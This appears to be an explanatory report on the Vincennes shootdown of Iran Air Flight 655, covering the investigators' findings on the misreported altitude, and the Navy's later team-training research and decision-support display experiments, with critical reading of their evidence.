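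The airline schedule could have supported that officer, but the identification supervisor had already checked it and found no match. In *The Fog of War*, Navy historian Cox (2018) blames this partly on the dark room, the different time zones of Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's delay.

Talk of fighters may have started before the Mode 2 transponder reply. The force air-defense coordinator and a radio operator both believed they had heard an F-14 reported at about 10:17, and the tactical information coordinator remembered a "possible F-4". If they were right, the reply seemed to confirm what people had already heard. But they were later recalling a few confused seconds, and may have misremembered the later announcement as coming earlier.

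Two other clues seemed to point to a fighter. Rogers believed that airliners kept to the center of their airways, and this one was more than three miles west of center. But the airway extended ten miles on either side, and the force air-defense coordinator's screen showed it as a single line. The pilot also did not answer the ship's radio warnings. The Vincennes sent most of them on the military distress frequency, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with takeoff and air traffic control to monitor the civil distress frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

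### How a climb became a descent

The tactical information coordinator could read the airliner's altitude on his console. He recalled reading 11,000 feet when the aircraft was 15 miles away, which matches the tapes. He then reported that it was descending when it was 11 miles away, possibly again at 10 miles, and again at nine, although the tapes show it climbing the whole time. His last report came as the missiles were launching, too late to affect the order to fire.

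He had been speaking up on the voice net whenever it was free because he feared the senior officers were forgetting about the aircraft, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. His own readout would have shown the aircraft climbing, so a faulty display does not explain the error.

Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have confused range with altitude, or given only the range, which listeners then took for altitude. The reported figures fit this explanation well. The coordinator remembered no change from 11,000 feet until the aircraft was 11 miles away, and then 10,000 feet at 10 miles. Crist described the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile, which is what someone would get by reading miles as thousands of feet. The coordinator gave his figures from memory, so they don't prove the explanation.

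Three other watchstanders supported his belief that the aircraft was descending, though Admiral Crowe pointed out that they might not have reached it independently. Several people also remembered the aircraft being at 7,800 feet before or at the moment of the shot. It did pass through 7,800 feet, but only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit. They may well have seen that altitude then and later remembered it as part of the approach.

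More than nine hours after the engagement, the ship's written report still mistakenly described the aircraft as at 7,800 feet and descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's first public statements with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had wrongly said that the aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor and flying faster than 500 miles an hour.

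### Why nobody caught the mistake

Before the Vincennes reached the Gulf, Rogers changed his watch organization. He expected the ship to coordinate air defense for the whole task force, so he put his best air-defense officer, who had served aboard for five years, in the seat to his left as force air-defense coordinator. A less experienced officer became the ship's own air-defense coordinator. Rogers had certified that officer as qualified even though the officer had not completed the Navy's qualification standard for the post.

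Crist's endorsement sometimes calls the experienced officer the anti-air warfare coordinator, though that was the title of the ship's post. Both men contributed to the failure. The force air-defense coordinator gave Rogers the wrong altitude. The ship's air-defense coordinator might have stopped the report before it reached the force coordinator, but he had lost much of his role.

Fogarty found that the change had left the ship's air-defense coordinator "acting largely as a console operator". The tactical information coordinator, who considered him weak, took the lead, and others accepted the tactical information coordinator's reports. As a result, the person making the mistake was also directing much of the air team's attention. Crist thought replacing the experienced officer had removed a second check on information from the air-defense consoles.

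The force air-defense coordinator could have supplied that check, but he had three jobs. He was responsible for the ship's air defense and the force's, and he reported the air and surface battles to Less by radio. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identified him as Commander Lustig. He had a readout in front of him, and Crist wrote that a quick look would have shown the aircraft climbing. Instead he passed the reports of a descent on to Rogers. He later said he had "no reason to doubt" the people who made them.

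The tactical action officer was occupied with the surface fight. One main gun had jammed, so he turned the ship hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the gunboats. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks and consoles.

Rogers was also watching the gunboats, on a large screen that could not show the airliner's altitude. He did not usually read the numbers on his own console, because he considered his operators better trained to do it. He therefore relied on Lustig for the altitude, Lustig relied on the tactical information coordinator, and neither officer checked the reported altitude against the readout.

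Rogers did not accept every recommendation, however. Lustig had asked to engage at 20 miles, but Rogers waited because the electronic warfare operators had not detected a fighter's radar. He was looking for evidence that did not come from the transponder or the voice reports. But an F-14 could fly with its radar off, and none of the three American ships nearby detected the airliner's weather radar, so the absence of a signal was consistent with either aircraft.

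Crist defended the new watch organization as a sound tactical decision, and thought Rogers could not have foreseen the result. The crew had practiced it near the Philippines in May. In one exercise, they had to distinguish attacking aircraft from ordinary air traffic, and they appear to have managed it. But they had never been in combat, and they had missed two exercises that ships bound for the Gulf normally completed because they deployed early. The May exercise was not enough to show that the arrangement would work during a real surface battle.

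Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computers for tactical information. They showed the airliner's correct altitude, but the crew reported a wrong one aloud.

### Did the altitude report decide the matter?

Crist and Crowe agreed that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he knew, but disagreed about how much the false report of a descent affected his decision. Crist thought Lustig's last report, that the aircraft was rapidly descending toward the ship, "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that this one report had settled the matter.

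Crowe pointed out that an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still attack the ship. Rogers also had to consider unanswered radio calls, an aircraft approaching from a military airfield, and a surface battle. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. Rogers testified that the altitude was one piece of information among many.

The timing gives Crist's view some support. Rogers already had most of the other evidence when the aircraft was 20 miles away, and he held fire. Crew members then told him the aircraft was descending and speeding up. It was also getting closer, which by itself might have forced a decision, because Rogers was running out of room to use his missiles and an attacker at that distance could already have fired some of Iran's missiles at the ship.

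Crowe mainly addressed whether Rogers would have fired without the false report. A correct report would have removed a reason to fire and also given Rogers a reason to wait, because it would have shown that the aircraft was climbing through 12,000 feet. Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft had no hostile intent. The mistake therefore mattered more than Crowe allowed, but Rogers might still have fired at an unidentified aircraft so close to the ship.

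### Scenario fulfillment

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a Navy physiologist to help explain why the crew's reports differed from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced they know what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit. On this account, the tactical information coordinator believed an F-14 was attacking, so he perceived the descent he expected.

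Fogarty accepted that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion might have played a major role. Crist also mentioned fatigue. These factors would help explain how a trained operator could report the opposite of what his console showed, and why the second transponder check did not change his mind.

From about 10:20, the coordinator seems to have been convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, yet he still had its altitude right three minutes later, so his belief alone does not explain why his altitude error began when it did. The pressure of the last minute may have triggered it, or he may have begun to confuse range with altitude. The specialists arrived after the formal hearings had closed and were interpreting an event that nobody could repeat. Scenario fulfillment is a plausible description of what happened to him, but the inquiry had no way to test it.

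### A second aircraft

Dotterway (1992) proposes an organizational explanation in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis. Dotterway argues that the team failed to distinguish between two aircraft mainly because it lacked corrective feedback, and that stress mattered less than investigators had thought. Corrective feedback is information that reveals an error in time to fix it. For example, a thermostat measures a room's temperature and turns the heating off when the room is warm enough.

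The explanation depends on a change of track number. The Vincennes first reported the airliner over the data link as track 4474, while the frigate USS Sides reported it as 4131. The system then kept 4131 for the airliner and assigned 4474 to another aircraft. According to Dotterway, who interviewed Rogers, Rogers did not realize that the number had changed and asked about 4474 at about 10:22. Someone answered that it was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

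The tapes offer some support. During that minute an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, and the data showed an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the approaching aircraft flying at 445 and 450 knots, although the airliner never exceeded about 385. They could have taken that speed from track 4474. If the person who answered Rogers had given the range too, the mix-up would have been obvious.

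Cox presents the mix-up as fact and identifies the other aircraft as an American jet descending toward its carrier. Fogarty does not go that far in his report. He found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 and concluded that a track crossover on the data link had not occurred. Rogers could still have asked his question using an old number. But it is unclear whether anyone announced the data for 4474 on the voice net, and the account of Rogers's question comes from an officer with an obvious interest in how people explained the shootdown.

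The second aircraft also doesn't easily explain the last reports. The system dropped track 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator selected it, apparently before the tactical information coordinator first reported a descent. He was giving ranges of about ten miles, but the second aircraft was 110 miles away. An answer about the wrong aircraft may have made Rogers more ready to believe reports of a descent, but the coordinator's error probably had a separate cause.

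Dotterway's point about feedback does not depend on the track number. The team had no reliable way to check an alarming report against the recorded data before the report reached the captain, and the crowded voice net made it harder to ask questions. This would have been a weakness whether the coordinator misread his display, distorted what he saw, or heard about another aircraft.

### The view from USS Sides

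The Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, watched the same aircraft on its own radar. Its crew heard the Vincennes call it an F-14, but they saw it climb to about 11,000 feet and read a civil transponder code close to the real one. One crew member recalled identifying it as a Haj flight, the crews' name for this regular service. Another remembered that they had told the ship's TAO, who did not recall hearing this. An observer described growing excitement and yelling in the room about a commercial aircraft.

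According to Cox, Commander David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, had his missile radar illuminate the aircraft to see whether it would react. A military pilot would probably have received a warning and turned, but this aircraft flew on. Carlson concluded that it was an airliner. He assumed that the Vincennes, with its far better radar, had a clearer picture, and did not transmit his assessment.

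The Department of Defense report is more cautious about what Carlson believed. It records that he judged the aircraft not to be a threat partly because an F-14 had little ability to attack ships, which would matter only if he still thought it might be an F-14. Carlson also had an easier decision because the aircraft was going to pass his ship and the Sides was not fighting gunboats. Even so, his crew read the altitude correctly with a less capable system. A short message that the aircraft was climbing would have given Rogers a report from outside his own team.

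Some other captains blamed Rogers for getting into the surface battle at all. Cox describes him as particularly aggressive, and writes that the Vincennes had crossed into Iranian territorial waters while pursuing the gunboats. Less did not know this when he allowed the ship to open fire on them, and the Navy left it out of the first public version of Fogarty's report. The pursuit helps explain why the captain and the TAO had so little attention to spare for the airliner, though it does not explain the transponder error.

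### Changes the reviewers wanted

Fogarty recommended that the Vincennes strengthen the post of ship's air-defense coordinator and stop using the force air-defense coordinator as a radio talker. He also wanted the ship's formal battle doctrine to include the watch organization it used in the Gulf.

Crowe also recommended that one of the two air-defense coordinators confirm or reject any important report, such as a descending altitude, especially if it changes the situation just as the captain is about to fire. On the Vincennes, this would have required one of them to look at a readout for a second or two. Crowe also asked for better discipline on the voice circuits and a more formal way of identifying targets when airliners were nearby.

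Fogarty asked the Navy to investigate a mode that made the range gate follow the selected track, which would have removed the cause of the Mode 2 error. He also wanted an option to show altitude on the large screens, and Crowe suggested displaying the words "ascending" or "descending". If Rogers and the TAO had looked away from the gunboats, either display would have let them see that the spoken report was wrong without turning to another console.

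Fogarty proposed training exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners, with civil transponder codes, close to simulated attackers. Crews would have to practice deciding not to shoot. He also asked for a review of how the Navy trained its transponder operators.

Fogarty and Crist both wanted more research on stress in modern warships, and their concern led to the decision-making research the Navy began after the shootdown. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the changes would include psychological testing of Aegis operators. Testing might identify people who perform badly under pressure, but it would not have moved the range gate or restored the air-defense coordinator's role.

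## Which team training methods followed, and do they work?

The research that Fogarty and Crist had asked for became the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress program, or TADMUS. The Office of Naval Technology sponsored it at first, and later the Office of Naval Research did. The program ran from about 1990 until the late 1990s, and its researchers developed or adapted six main methods of training a combat information center (CIC) team. Several of these methods seemed to improve teams' performance in simulators. But the experiments were small, and there appears to be no public study of whether the training changed results in combat.

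### The program and its test facility

Two Navy laboratories shared the work on TADMUS. One in San Diego studied how commanders make decisions and designed a display to help them, while one in Orlando studied training. TADMUS looked at what people did with information once they had it. Earlier programs had mostly tried to give commanders more time by making computers process and display information faster, according to Green's 1994 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*.

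The researchers needed a simulator that could record every member of a team. Hutchins and Duffy (1992), in *Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams*, describe how the Navy adapted a 1984 trainer that ran on personal computers and had taught crews to hunt submarines. The new facility, DEFTT, had six linked computers that simulated the Aegis stations of the commanding officer (CO), tactical action officer (TAO), air-defense coordinator, tactical information coordinator, identification supervisor and electronic warfare supervisor.

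An experimenter ran the scenario from a seventh computer, which could move up to 150 simulated ships and aircraft. Each team member wore a headset and could listen to two voice channels at once. Researchers played the pilots, foreign controllers and battle group commander whom the team might call. The system made a timed record of voices and console actions, which Fogarty had lacked for the Vincennes.

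The simulator was simpler than a ship. Green notes that it gave every operator an ideal, uncluttered data-link picture, so teams did not have to sort out duplicate tracks or changed track numbers. The simulator was therefore better suited to studying how people share information than to studying how they cope with bad data from the network.

### Shared mental models and volunteered reports

A mental model is a person's understanding of how something works, which they use to explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. *Distinguishing the Communication and Coordination Differences Between Superior and Good Teams* (Sperry, 1995), another Naval Postgraduate School thesis, describes two kinds that help a team. One is a shared understanding of the situation, so that teammates all expect an aircraft to turn at the same point on its route, for example. The other is an understanding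 of each other's jobs. An identification supervisor who knows that the TAO is trying to judge an aircraft's intent will report, without being asked, that the aircraft has started to climb.

Researchers say a team coordinates explicitly when its members ask each other for information, and implicitly when they volunteer it. Asking works well when the team has time, but it uses the voice circuit twice, once for the question and once for the answer, and the person asking has to stop and think of the question. The program's researchers therefore expected good teams to ask less and volunteer more as their workload rose.

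They measured this with an anticipation ratio, the number of messages that pass on information divided by the number that request it. Suppose a team sends 40 reports and 20 requests in a quiet period, which gives a ratio of 2. If it sends 45 reports and 9 requests in a busy period, the ratio rises to 5, and its members are probably anticipating each other's needs better.

A high ratio is useful only if the reports are correct and someone needs them. On the Vincennes, the tactical information coordinator volunteered false reports that the aircraft was descending, and his teammates shared his mental model of an attacking F-14. A shared model makes a team faster, but it also makes members less likely to object when the model is wrong.

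One of the program's own experiments showed this danger. In a simulated air-defense task, leaders fed their current assessment back to their subordinates. Sperry reports that the teams then relied less on explicit coordination, as the researchers had hoped, but made more errors.

Shared mental models are also hard to measure. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), who pooled past studies of them, call measurement the "thorn in the side" of this research. One technique is to have people sort cards about teamwork into groups and compare the results. Smith-Jentsch, Campbell and colleagues (2001), in *Measuring teamwork mental models to support training needs assessment, development, and evaluation*, found that trainees sorted the cards more consistently after one hour of computer-based training. This is evidence that they had learned the categories, but they could have done so without getting better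 at reporting a contact.

### Training for stress and for doubt

Stress exposure training has three stages. Students first learn how stress affects the body, attention and teamwork. They then learn ways to control their reactions, such as relaxing tense muscles and shifting their attention from worries back to the task. Finally, they practice in simulated combat while instructors gradually add time pressure, ambiguous contacts and a heavier workload.

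*Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer* (McCarthy, Johnston and Paris) describes a computer lesson on the second stage. The student plays a combat systems coordinator who discovers that the data link has failed and that the tactical information coordinator did not report it. In one version, the student yells at the tactical information coordinator and then at the CIC supervisor, while the rest of the team waits for directions that do not come. In the other, the student relaxes, asks what happened, learns that the link's frequency has changed and restores the connection. The student waits until a debrief to ask why nobody changed the frequency on time.

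Critical thinking training teaches officers to question their own explanations of events. Hutchins and colleagues write that experienced officers usually recognize a situation from memory, but when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory, they build a story to explain it. An officer with full data on an aircraft would use about twelve variables to judge its identity and intent, and many of them are ambiguous. For instance, an aircraft below 10,000 feet is more of a potential threat and one above 20,000 feet generally is not, but altitudes in between tell an officer little. The airliner was in that range for the last two minutes before the Vincennes fired.

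Marvin Cohen and his coworkers developed the program's method, which has four steps: story, test, evaluate and plan. A TAO might apply these steps, for example, to the belief that an approaching aircraft is a fighter on an attack run.

1. The TAO tells the whole story, including where the fighter came from, why it is attacking now and what it should do next.
2. The TAO tests the story against the evidence and finds that the aircraft is climbing, which does not fit well.
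3. The TAO evaluates the assumptions needed to keep the story, such as that the pilot is climbing to disguise the attack. The TAO also imagines learning that the story is false, and tries to explain how that could be.
4. The TAO plans for the chance of being wrong, perhaps by having someone read the altitude again while the missile crew gets ready.

This takes time, so officers also learn to check first that the stakes are high, the situation is unusual and the delay is acceptable. With an aircraft eight minutes away, a TAO could go through all four steps more than once, but a sea-skimming missile would leave no time for them.

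McCarthy and colleagues report that stress exposure, critical thinking and team leader training improved performance in experiments. But two of those colleagues, Johnston and Paris, worked at the Orlando laboratory that developed the training, so their judgment is not independent.

### Learning a teammate's job

In cross-training, team members study, watch or practice each other's jobs. For example, an identification supervisor might run the tactical information coordinator's console for one exercise and learn how long it takes to match two tracks. The supervisor should then have a better idea of when to interrupt the coordinator. The two may also be able to help each other when one is overloaded.

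Practicing every job takes a lot of time on scarce consoles. Duncan and his coauthors describe a less demanding approach, a personal-computer trainer that plays teammates' voices while showing a scenario on screen. Their findings with Navy personnel suggest that it improved team performance and people's knowledge of other roles.

Knowing a teammate's job may not be enough when something unexpected happens. *Training Adaptive Teams* (2010) compared cross-training with two other methods in 26 teams working with simulated uncrewed aircraft. In one of the other methods, perturbation training, instructors disrupt the team's usual way of coordinating so that it has to find another. The paper recommends perturbation training for simulators because teams can apply the experience to new situations. In a CIC exercise, an instructor might cut the circuit between the TAO and the air-defense coordinator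 to see how the team gets its reports through.

### The adaptation and coordination experiment

Team adaptation and coordination training teaches team members to recognize the signs of stress and adapt by volunteering information, monitoring each other's workload and helping anyone who is falling behind. They watch scripted videos of good and bad teamwork and practice in two simulated scenarios. The training ends with a video of a retired rear admiral summarizing the principles of teamwork.

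The research company Alphatech tested this training on 60 people in 12 five-member teams. Half were students at the Surface Warfare Officers School in Newport and half at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey. They filled all the DEFTT stations except the CO's. Four teams got the training described above. Another four got the same training plus a prompt every three minutes for the TAO to give a short situation report, so that the others would know the TAO's view and could report anything that differed from it. The last four, the control group, received no significant training.

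Each team went through two scenarios before the training stage and two after it, one of each pair with low stress and one with high stress. The scenarios lasted 25 to 30 minutes, and the high-stress versions had more contacts and more ambiguity. Observers rated 15 aspects of teamwork and 12 aspects of performance on scales from 1 to 7. Green calculated these averages:

| Group | Performance before | Performance after | Gain | Teamwork before | Teamwork after | Gain |
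|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.56 | 3.58 | 0.02 | 3.40 | 3.53 | 0.13 |
| Training | 3.56 | 4.28 | 0.72 | 3.54 | 4.26 | 0.73 |
| Training and situation reports | 4.69 | 5.52 | 0.83 | 4.56 | 5.42 | 0.86 |

On both performance and teamwork, the trained teams gained about 0.6 standard deviations more than the control group, and the teams with situation reports gained about 0.7 more. The standard deviation here is that of the control group's scores before training. These are moderate to fairly large effects. The differences between groups were statistically significant after adjustment for the teams' starting scores (p = 0.011 for performance and p = 0.008 for teamwork).

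The p-values are probably too low. Green's analysis treated 24 scores, two for each team, as independent. But a team that does well in one scenario will often do well in the next, so the scores provide less evidence than scores from 24 separate teams would. With only four teams in each group, one unusual team could also change the group's average a lot. The trained teams also had extra practice in the simulator, which could explain part of their improvement.

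The teams that used situation reports gained only about a tenth of a point more in performance than the teams with training alone, and Green did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. They finished 1.94 points above the control group, but that overstates the benefit of the reports because they had already been 1.13 points ahead before any training. Green also warned that a TAO's situation reports could discourage disagreement, and wanted teams trained to voice it.

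The ratings are another weak point. Different observers scored the teams at the two schools, and the observers at Monterey generally gave higher marks. The observers listened to the teams over headphones, so they could hear which teams gave regular situation reports and may have expected those teams to do better.

Two accounts of the experiment also disagree about stress. *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training* (Serfaty, 1996) reports that the training improved performance "especially in conditions of high stress". Green found no significant effect of stress on the scores. In his data, teams with the basic training improved more in the low-stress scenarios than in the high-stress ones, and teams with situation reports improved equally in both. Green analyzed only two of the experiment's five kinds of measure, so Serfaty may have relied on other data. Serfaty also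 reports a dramatic shift toward volunteering information, which the training was meant to produce.

Sperry compared the four best teams with the three worst, regardless of their training. The best teams had better teamwork ratings and more confidence in their TAOs, but also felt a heavier workload. The teamwork result is weak evidence that good teamwork causes good performance, because the same observers scored both. The workload result suggests that feeling busy doesn't necessarily mean a sailor's team is struggling. Sperry also found that teams communicated and coordinated less well under high stress, so the scenarios had some effect on behavior, even though Green detected none on overall performance.

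### Teaching a team to correct itself

In a traditional debrief, the leader goes through the exercise in order and tells people what they did wrong. Team leader training instead teaches leaders to admit a mistake of their own first, ask others to describe theirs, and limit criticism to specific actions. This should make a junior operator more willing to mention a problem that the leader missed.

Guided team self-correction, or team dimensional training, gives that discussion a structure. Before an exercise, the leader explains four dimensions of teamwork:

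- Information exchange means using all available sources, passing information to the people who need it before they ask, and summarizing the wider situation.
- Communication means making complete reports in standard words, speaking clearly and avoiding unnecessary talk.
- Supporting behavior means correcting teammates' errors, and offering or asking for help when someone has too much to do.
- Initiative and leadership means giving guidance or suggestions and stating what is most important.

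Observers write down examples during the exercise. Afterward, the leader briefly reviews what happened, then takes one dimension at a time and asks the team for good and bad examples. The leader adds the observers' notes only when the team has missed something. The team then agrees on what to do differently in the next exercise.

Suppose a team debriefs a failed data link like the one in McCarthy's lesson. The TAO starts by admitting to shouting over the net and blocking it for several seconds. Under information exchange, the tactical information coordinator explains that he saw the link go down but wrongly assumed the combat systems coordinator would have an alarm for it. Under communication, the team recalls that someone said "we've lost it" without mentioning the link. Under supporting behavior, the identification supervisor says she noticed that several tracks had stopped updating but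 did not want to interrupt the tactical information coordinator, who looked busy. Under initiative and leadership, the TAO realizes that nobody had been told who should call for a frequency change.

The team decides that whoever first notices a link failure will say "link down", and that the combat systems coordinator will acknowledge it and take charge of the repair. The instructor puts another link failure in the next exercise to see if they do it. In a traditional debrief, the team might have learned only that the tactical information coordinator failed to make a report, and not that he had a mistaken belief about a teammate's console. He would probably have kept that belief if the TAO had simply reprimanded him.

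*Guided Team Self-Correction* (Smith-Jentsch, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues, 2008) compared guided self-correction with the less participative, chronological debriefs then typical of Navy command and control teams. In a study of 25 teams, those that used guided self-correction developed more accurate mental models of teamwork. In another study, of 13 teams, those using the method showed better teamwork and got better results.

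These studies used working Navy teams and compared one debrief with another, so extra attention or practice is less likely to explain their results than it is to explain those of the Alphatech experiment. But 13 teams is a small sample. If six teams used one method and seven the other, their averages would have to differ by at least 1.2 standard deviations for a simple comparison to be statistically significant. Small studies can therefore detect only very large differences, and those they detect are often larger than the true effect.

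Some support comes from outside the Navy. In a comparison of the two kinds of debrief, 76 flight controllers at NASA's Johnson Space Center perceived a more open climate in the guided ones. An open climate matters for getting junior operators to report their own mistakes, but it doesn't show how well the controllers control a spacecraft.

### How far the results reach

Many participants in these experiments were not experienced CIC watchstanders. In the Alphatech experiment, every TAO had done the job before, but 17 of the 60 participants had never served at sea. Training people to volunteer information may help beginners more than a crew that has worked together for months, though such a crew may have more bad habits to correct.

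The Alphatech teams also ran their final scenarios immediately after training, so the results do not show how much they would have remembered six months later, or how much a ship's team would lose when some members transferred. Because the training taught many of the behaviors that observers scored, a team could raise its teamwork rating by doing what the videos had shown. The performance ratings are better evidence, but they came from the same observers.

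Simulated stress is mild compared with that of a real attack. Green doubted that any experiment could reproduce the stress of the high seas, and argued that a single unknown aircraft could be as stressful for a ship's crew as a crowded screen. Crews in the simulator risked neither dying nor shooting down a real airliner full of passengers. The training may work less well under greater fear, but it could also matter more, since Sperry's results suggest that stress damages the skills the training teaches.

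Reviewers have long criticized the quality of this research. The National Research Council's *Training in Teams* (1994) found that researchers rarely fully described the nature and purpose of the training they studied, and tended to treat all team training as the same. This makes it hard to know which part of a program helped. The Alphatech training, for example, combined lessons on stress with coordination strategies, videos and practice, so a good result for the package does not show that each part is worth a crew's time.

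Later evidence from other kinds of teams is more encouraging. A pooled analysis of 93 results from 2,650 teams found that team training had moderate, positive relationships with knowledge, attitudes, teamwork and performance. *An Evaluation of Generic Teamwork Skills Training with Action Teams* tested 65 four-person teams on a command-and-control simulator and found that even general teamwork training improved knowledge and skills. These results make it more likely that the TADMUS methods help, but they do not show how much the methods would help an Aegis crew, whose members have already had far more training than most teams in such studies.

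### What the Navy uses today

Serfaty wrote in 1996 that naval command crews lacked systematic team training, but the Navy now has more of it. CIMSEC's *On the Cutting Edge of U.S. Navy Exercising* describes Surface Warfare Advanced Tactical Training, which begins with classes in port and ends with live firing at sea. Senior mentors and specialist tactics instructors teach crews a cycle of planning, briefing, executing and debriefing. Like guided self-correction, this cycle makes the debrief part of the exercise, but crews could follow it and still hold a traditional debrief in which the leader does most of the talking.

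Crews also train themselves on board. *From the Foundry to the Fight* (Goins, 2026) reports on the integrated training team of USS Iwo Jima, an amphibious assault ship. It is not an Aegis ship, but the same practice on a destroyer would let crew members observe a watch team and lead its debrief without waiting for instructors from shore.

Simulators have improved much more clearly. In 2018 the Navy delivered a trainer for air and missile defense and antisubmarine warfare to sites in San Diego and Norfolk. It runs the ships' own tactical software in virtual form. According to NAVSEA, the Navy's ship engineering command, instructors can replay a crew's decisions on a full screen during the debrief. The video report *Navy's Most Capable Combat Systems Trainer Ever* adds that the trainer records what actually happened in the scenario, what the consoles displayed and what people said.

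These recordings could settle the kind of question that the Vincennes inquiry had to leave open, such as whether an operator misread an altitude or read it correctly and said something else. They cannot show what the operator believed, so the instructor still has to ask. A replay can also lead an instructor to go through the exercise minute by minute, the kind of debrief that did worse in the 2008 studies.

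No public study appears to link any of the six methods to results in combat. Such a study would be difficult because Aegis crews have fought few engagements, the Navy classifies many of the details, and it can hardly leave some crews untrained for comparison. Crews in the Red Sea since 2023 also had newer software and equipment than crews in the 1990s, and the Navy has retrained crews since USS Gettysburg fired on friendly aircraft in 2024. If a crew shoots down a missile after practicing guided debriefs, that success alone doesn't show whether the debriefs helped.

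## Can better displays or smaller teams do the work?

TADMUS researchers also built a display called the decision support system (DSS) for the commanding officer (CO) and tactical action officer (TAO) to use as a pair. In a simulator, it helped experienced teams notice dangerous contacts earlier. The Navy then tried consoles and software meant to let about half as many people run a ship's air defense. Small crews using them did as well as full Aegis crews or better. But few teams took part in these tests, and all the new equipment was experimental.

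### A display for the CO and TAO

The designers began with studies of how COs and TAOs judge a contact. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that 87 percent of the information exchanges involved in assessing a situation consisted of matching events to ones the officers had seen before, and only 12 percent of building a story to explain the events. The designers therefore tried to help officers recognize situations. Hutchins and colleagues write that earlier decision aids had mostly generated and compared options, which takes too long in an air attack.

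In tests with existing displays, experienced officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and attributed their own ship's actions to the wrong track. Some kept their first judgment of a threat for the whole scenario, regardless of what they learned later. The Vincennes team had made at least one of these errors when it reported that a climbing aircraft was descending, and it may also have confused track numbers.

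The DSS used data that the ship's computers already held and left the decision to the officers. Its Track Profile module plotted an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship and replayed the aircraft's history each time someone selected it. It also showed the ranges of the aircraft's weapons and the ship's own. Next to it, a summary of the track's data included an arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing, level or descending. After the Vincennes shootdown, Admiral Crowe had suggested a similar cue for the large screens.

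Another module, Comparison to Norms, used colored squares to show how closely a contact matched the pattern of a known threat. Officers disliked it and did not use it as intended, so the designers dropped it from the next version.

The Response Manager showed the ship's pre-planned actions as bars on a scale of distance. An officer could see when to question an aircraft by radio, when to warn it, and which steps the team had already taken. A list along the bottom of the screen ranked the most urgent tracks so that officers would be less likely to focus on one and forget the rest.

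### Why show evidence against the team's own view?

Someone who has decided that an aircraft is hostile tends to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. The Basis for Assessment module was meant to counter this by listing the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with what the team did not know and what it had to assume. The contrary evidence was on the same screen as the supporting evidence, so the officer did not have to think of looking for it.

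For Flight 655, the evidence for "threat" might have included the military airfield, the course toward the ship and the unanswered radio calls. The evidence against would have included the steady climb and the civil transponder code. The module might have listed as an assumption that the pilot had heard the warnings. The team can check such an assumption, for example by calling again on another frequency. In an example from Morrison and colleagues, the team assumes that an aircraft carries a weapon, and a friendly pilot could fly over to check.

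If someone had already entered a wrong identity or attached a signal to the wrong track, the module might list the error as evidence.

### The first experiment

Eight expert teams tested the DSS in DEFTT, the program's simulator. Each team ran two scenarios with its usual displays alone and two with the DSS added, and the researchers varied the order. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous contacts and little time.

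At set moments, the researchers asked each CO and TAO which contacts mattered most, then compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the DSS named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but there was no clear difference late in the scenario, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious. Teams with the DSS were also significantly more likely to take defensive action in time against an imminent threat. They did not warn more aircraft or illuminate more of them with radar, steps that could provoke a pilot who meant no harm.

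People also talked less. About a fifth of all messages were attempts to clear up uncertainty, and with the DSS fewer of these concerned speed, altitude or electronic signals. Questions about where a track was on the map were as common as before, because the DSS and the map were not linked. The next version combined the two.

The fall in spoken sensor reports was barely statistically significant, with a t value of 2.16 against a threshold of 2.13. Judging by the degrees of freedom, the analysis seems to have counted each team twice. With one comparison per team, the threshold would have been 2.36, though the t value would also have changed.

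The experiment could not separate the effects of the modules. COs and TAOs looked at the DSS in 66 percent of the observers' checks, mostly at its upper half, where the profile, summary and response modules were. Officers rated Basis for Assessment, which was in the lower half, as a substantial help when data conflicted and they had time to read it, but nobody measured whether it changed a fixed first impression. The gains could have come entirely from the altitude plot and the list of actions.

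### A list of actions can shape the order

St. John (1998), in *The Impact of a Response Management Tool*, tested whether the list of responses shown to officers affected which ones they chose. Sixteen Navy officers viewed eight still pictures of air-defense situations for up to 15 seconds each and chose a response to each. Five pictures showed aircraft that the team assumed were commercial, and three showed assumed enemies. One version listed every response for every aircraft. Another listed only the five mildest responses for an assumed airliner or civil helicopter.

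The officers could order any response, but for assumed commercial aircraft they tended to choose from the list (p = .0001). Eight of the officers had been COs or TAOs, and the list influenced them as much as the others. The list did not change how dangerous the officers thought the aircraft were. St. John concluded that it worked like a memory aid, drawing attention to some responses without altering the officer's view of the situation.

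A tailored list gives the person who assigns an identity more influence over the CO's decision. If an identification supervisor wrongly labeled an attacker as commercial, the list would leave out the stronger responses just when the CO needed them. St. John also tried a full list with the suggested responses in color. Officers acted much as they did with the plain full list, so the colored list steered them less than the tailored one but may also have added little help.

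### The display combined with training

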